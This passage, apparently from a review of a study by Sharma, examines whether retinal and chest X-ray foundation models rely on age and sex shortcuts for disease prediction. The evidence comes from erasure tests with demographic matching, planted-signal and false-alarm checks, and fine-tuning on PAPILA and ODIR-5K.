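| | DINOv2-L | 0.016 | 0.0000 (9) | −0.0003 (2) |

When Sharma used all patients, erasure lowered the AUC in all 12 settings. Matching on age removed the loss for PAPILA and for fluid around the lungs. In four settings (RETFound on ODIR-5K and all three models for an enlarged heart), an excess loss remained after age matching and met the rule for shared signal. It disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex. The number of pairs hardly changed, so having less data does not explain the difference. Sex could still predict the disease among patients matched only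 on age, so the excess loss came from erasing that shortcut rather than from shared biology.

Sharma concludes that shortcuts are the best explanation in every setting. By the stated rule, however, two settings with tiny excesses remain inconclusive after matching on both variables: DINOv2-L for an enlarged heart (12 pairings) and DINOv2-B for fluid around the lungs (17 pairings).

### Planted signals and false alarms

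Finding no shared signal is informative only if the test would have detected one. To check this, Sharma shifted the features of diseased patients along the age direction by a quarter or half of a standard deviation, so that the model represented each of them as older. The table shows the results after matching on age and sex.

| Data and model | Shift | Loss on all patients | Excess loss on matched patients |
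|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, RETFound | None | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.004 |
| | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.007 |
| Enlarged heart, DINOv2-L | None | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.024 |

The excess loss grows with the planted signal but is much smaller than the loss on all patients. Sharma explains that the logistic regression can rebuild much of the erased signal from other features that correlate with it. In another experiment, Sharma defined the disease label by each patient's position along the age direction, and the test showed no excess loss.

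Sharma also planted shortcuts. When age was the only link between the label and demographics, the test should have found no shared signal. It found none in six random versions with RETFound but raised a false alarm in three of six with DINOv2. This shortcut was strong, as the classes differed in age by about ten years, twice the gap for glaucoma in ODIR-5K. When neither age nor sex affected the label, there were no false alarms in 12 versions. The false excesses reached about 0.005, so Sharma treats this as the test's resolution and does not interpret anything smaller. Another run, with a one-year caliper, gave a false excess of 0.006, so this limit may be slightly too low.

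Matching patients of exactly the same age did not remove the false alarms, possibly because age can help a classifier even on perfectly matched data, just as knowing a child's age helps a doctor interpret the child's height. In Sharma's artificial data, either old age or a strong planted sign could make a patient positive. Young positives therefore needed a stronger sign than old ones, so knowing the patient's age helped to interpret the sign. Using age this way would be neither a shortcut nor shared signal, but it does not explain why RETFound raised no false alarms.

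The test handled ordinary confounding well. Sharma kept all 316 glaucoma eyes in ODIR-5K and chose younger healthy people for comparison, which widened the age gap between the two groups from 5.3 to 9.3 years. RETFound's loss on all patients rose from 0.030 to 0.058, while its excess loss after age matching barely changed, going from 0.006 to 0.005.

These experiments support the conclusion about chest X-rays better than the one about ODIR-5K. For an enlarged heart, a planted signal that added 0.025 to the loss on all patients produced an excess of 0.010, so the test would probably have detected a shared signal large enough to explain DINOv2-L's whole loss of 0.023. On ODIR-5K, a planted signal that added 0.059 produced an excess of only 0.004, which is below the test's resolution. The real losses there were between 0.008 and 0.022, so a shared signal could account for much of them and go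 undetected. The disappearance of the sex residual shows that RETFound used a shortcut on these data, but it doesn't rule out that RETFound also used something else.

### Fine-tuning on a small, confounded collection

PAPILA has only 420 usable eyes from 210 people, and its healthy volunteers are younger than its patients, so Sharma could form only 79 pairs matched on age. That is too few to match on sex as well or to rule out a moderate loss. The negative values in the table are also hard to interpret. For RETFound and Dual-IFM, but not DINOv2, erasure raised the average AUC on matched eyes by about 0.01, probably because age-related variation is only noise once age no longer predicts the disease. This gain could cancel the harm from losing a shared signal, so an excess loss of zero or less does not prove that there was no such harm.

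The classifiers still had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.80 on the matched eyes. This may be real signal, but the age matching did not control for image quality. An ophthalmologist who did not know the scores reviewed healthy eyes that RETFound had scored very high or very low for glaucoma. Among the eyes with an image quality rating, five of the eight with high scores were rated fair or poor, compared with none of the nine with low scores. The people with high scores were also 15 years older on average than those with low scores, though their optic discs were similar in shape.

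A hospital would normally fine-tune such a model on its own task before using it. Sharma did this with RETFound three times, using different random seeds. On PAPILA, the AUC on all eyes barely changed, going from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837. A developer who looked only at that AUC would have missed two other changes. The correlation between glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. The AUC on the 79 matched pairs fell from 0.78 to between 0.72 and 0.74, so the gap between the two AUCs grew from 0.042 to about 0.10.

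The increase in the gap is uncertain with so few pairs. In one run, its 95% interval was 0.003 to 0.118. All three runs used the same patients, so their agreement shows that the random seed made little difference, but it doesn't make the sample larger.

On ODIR-5K, which has 6,713 eyes and a weaker link between age and glaucoma, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91 and left the gap at 0.011, so the improvement also held for people of the same age. The two collections differ in both size and confounding, so we cannot tell from Sharma's results which difference made fine-tuning strengthen the shortcut on PAPILA.
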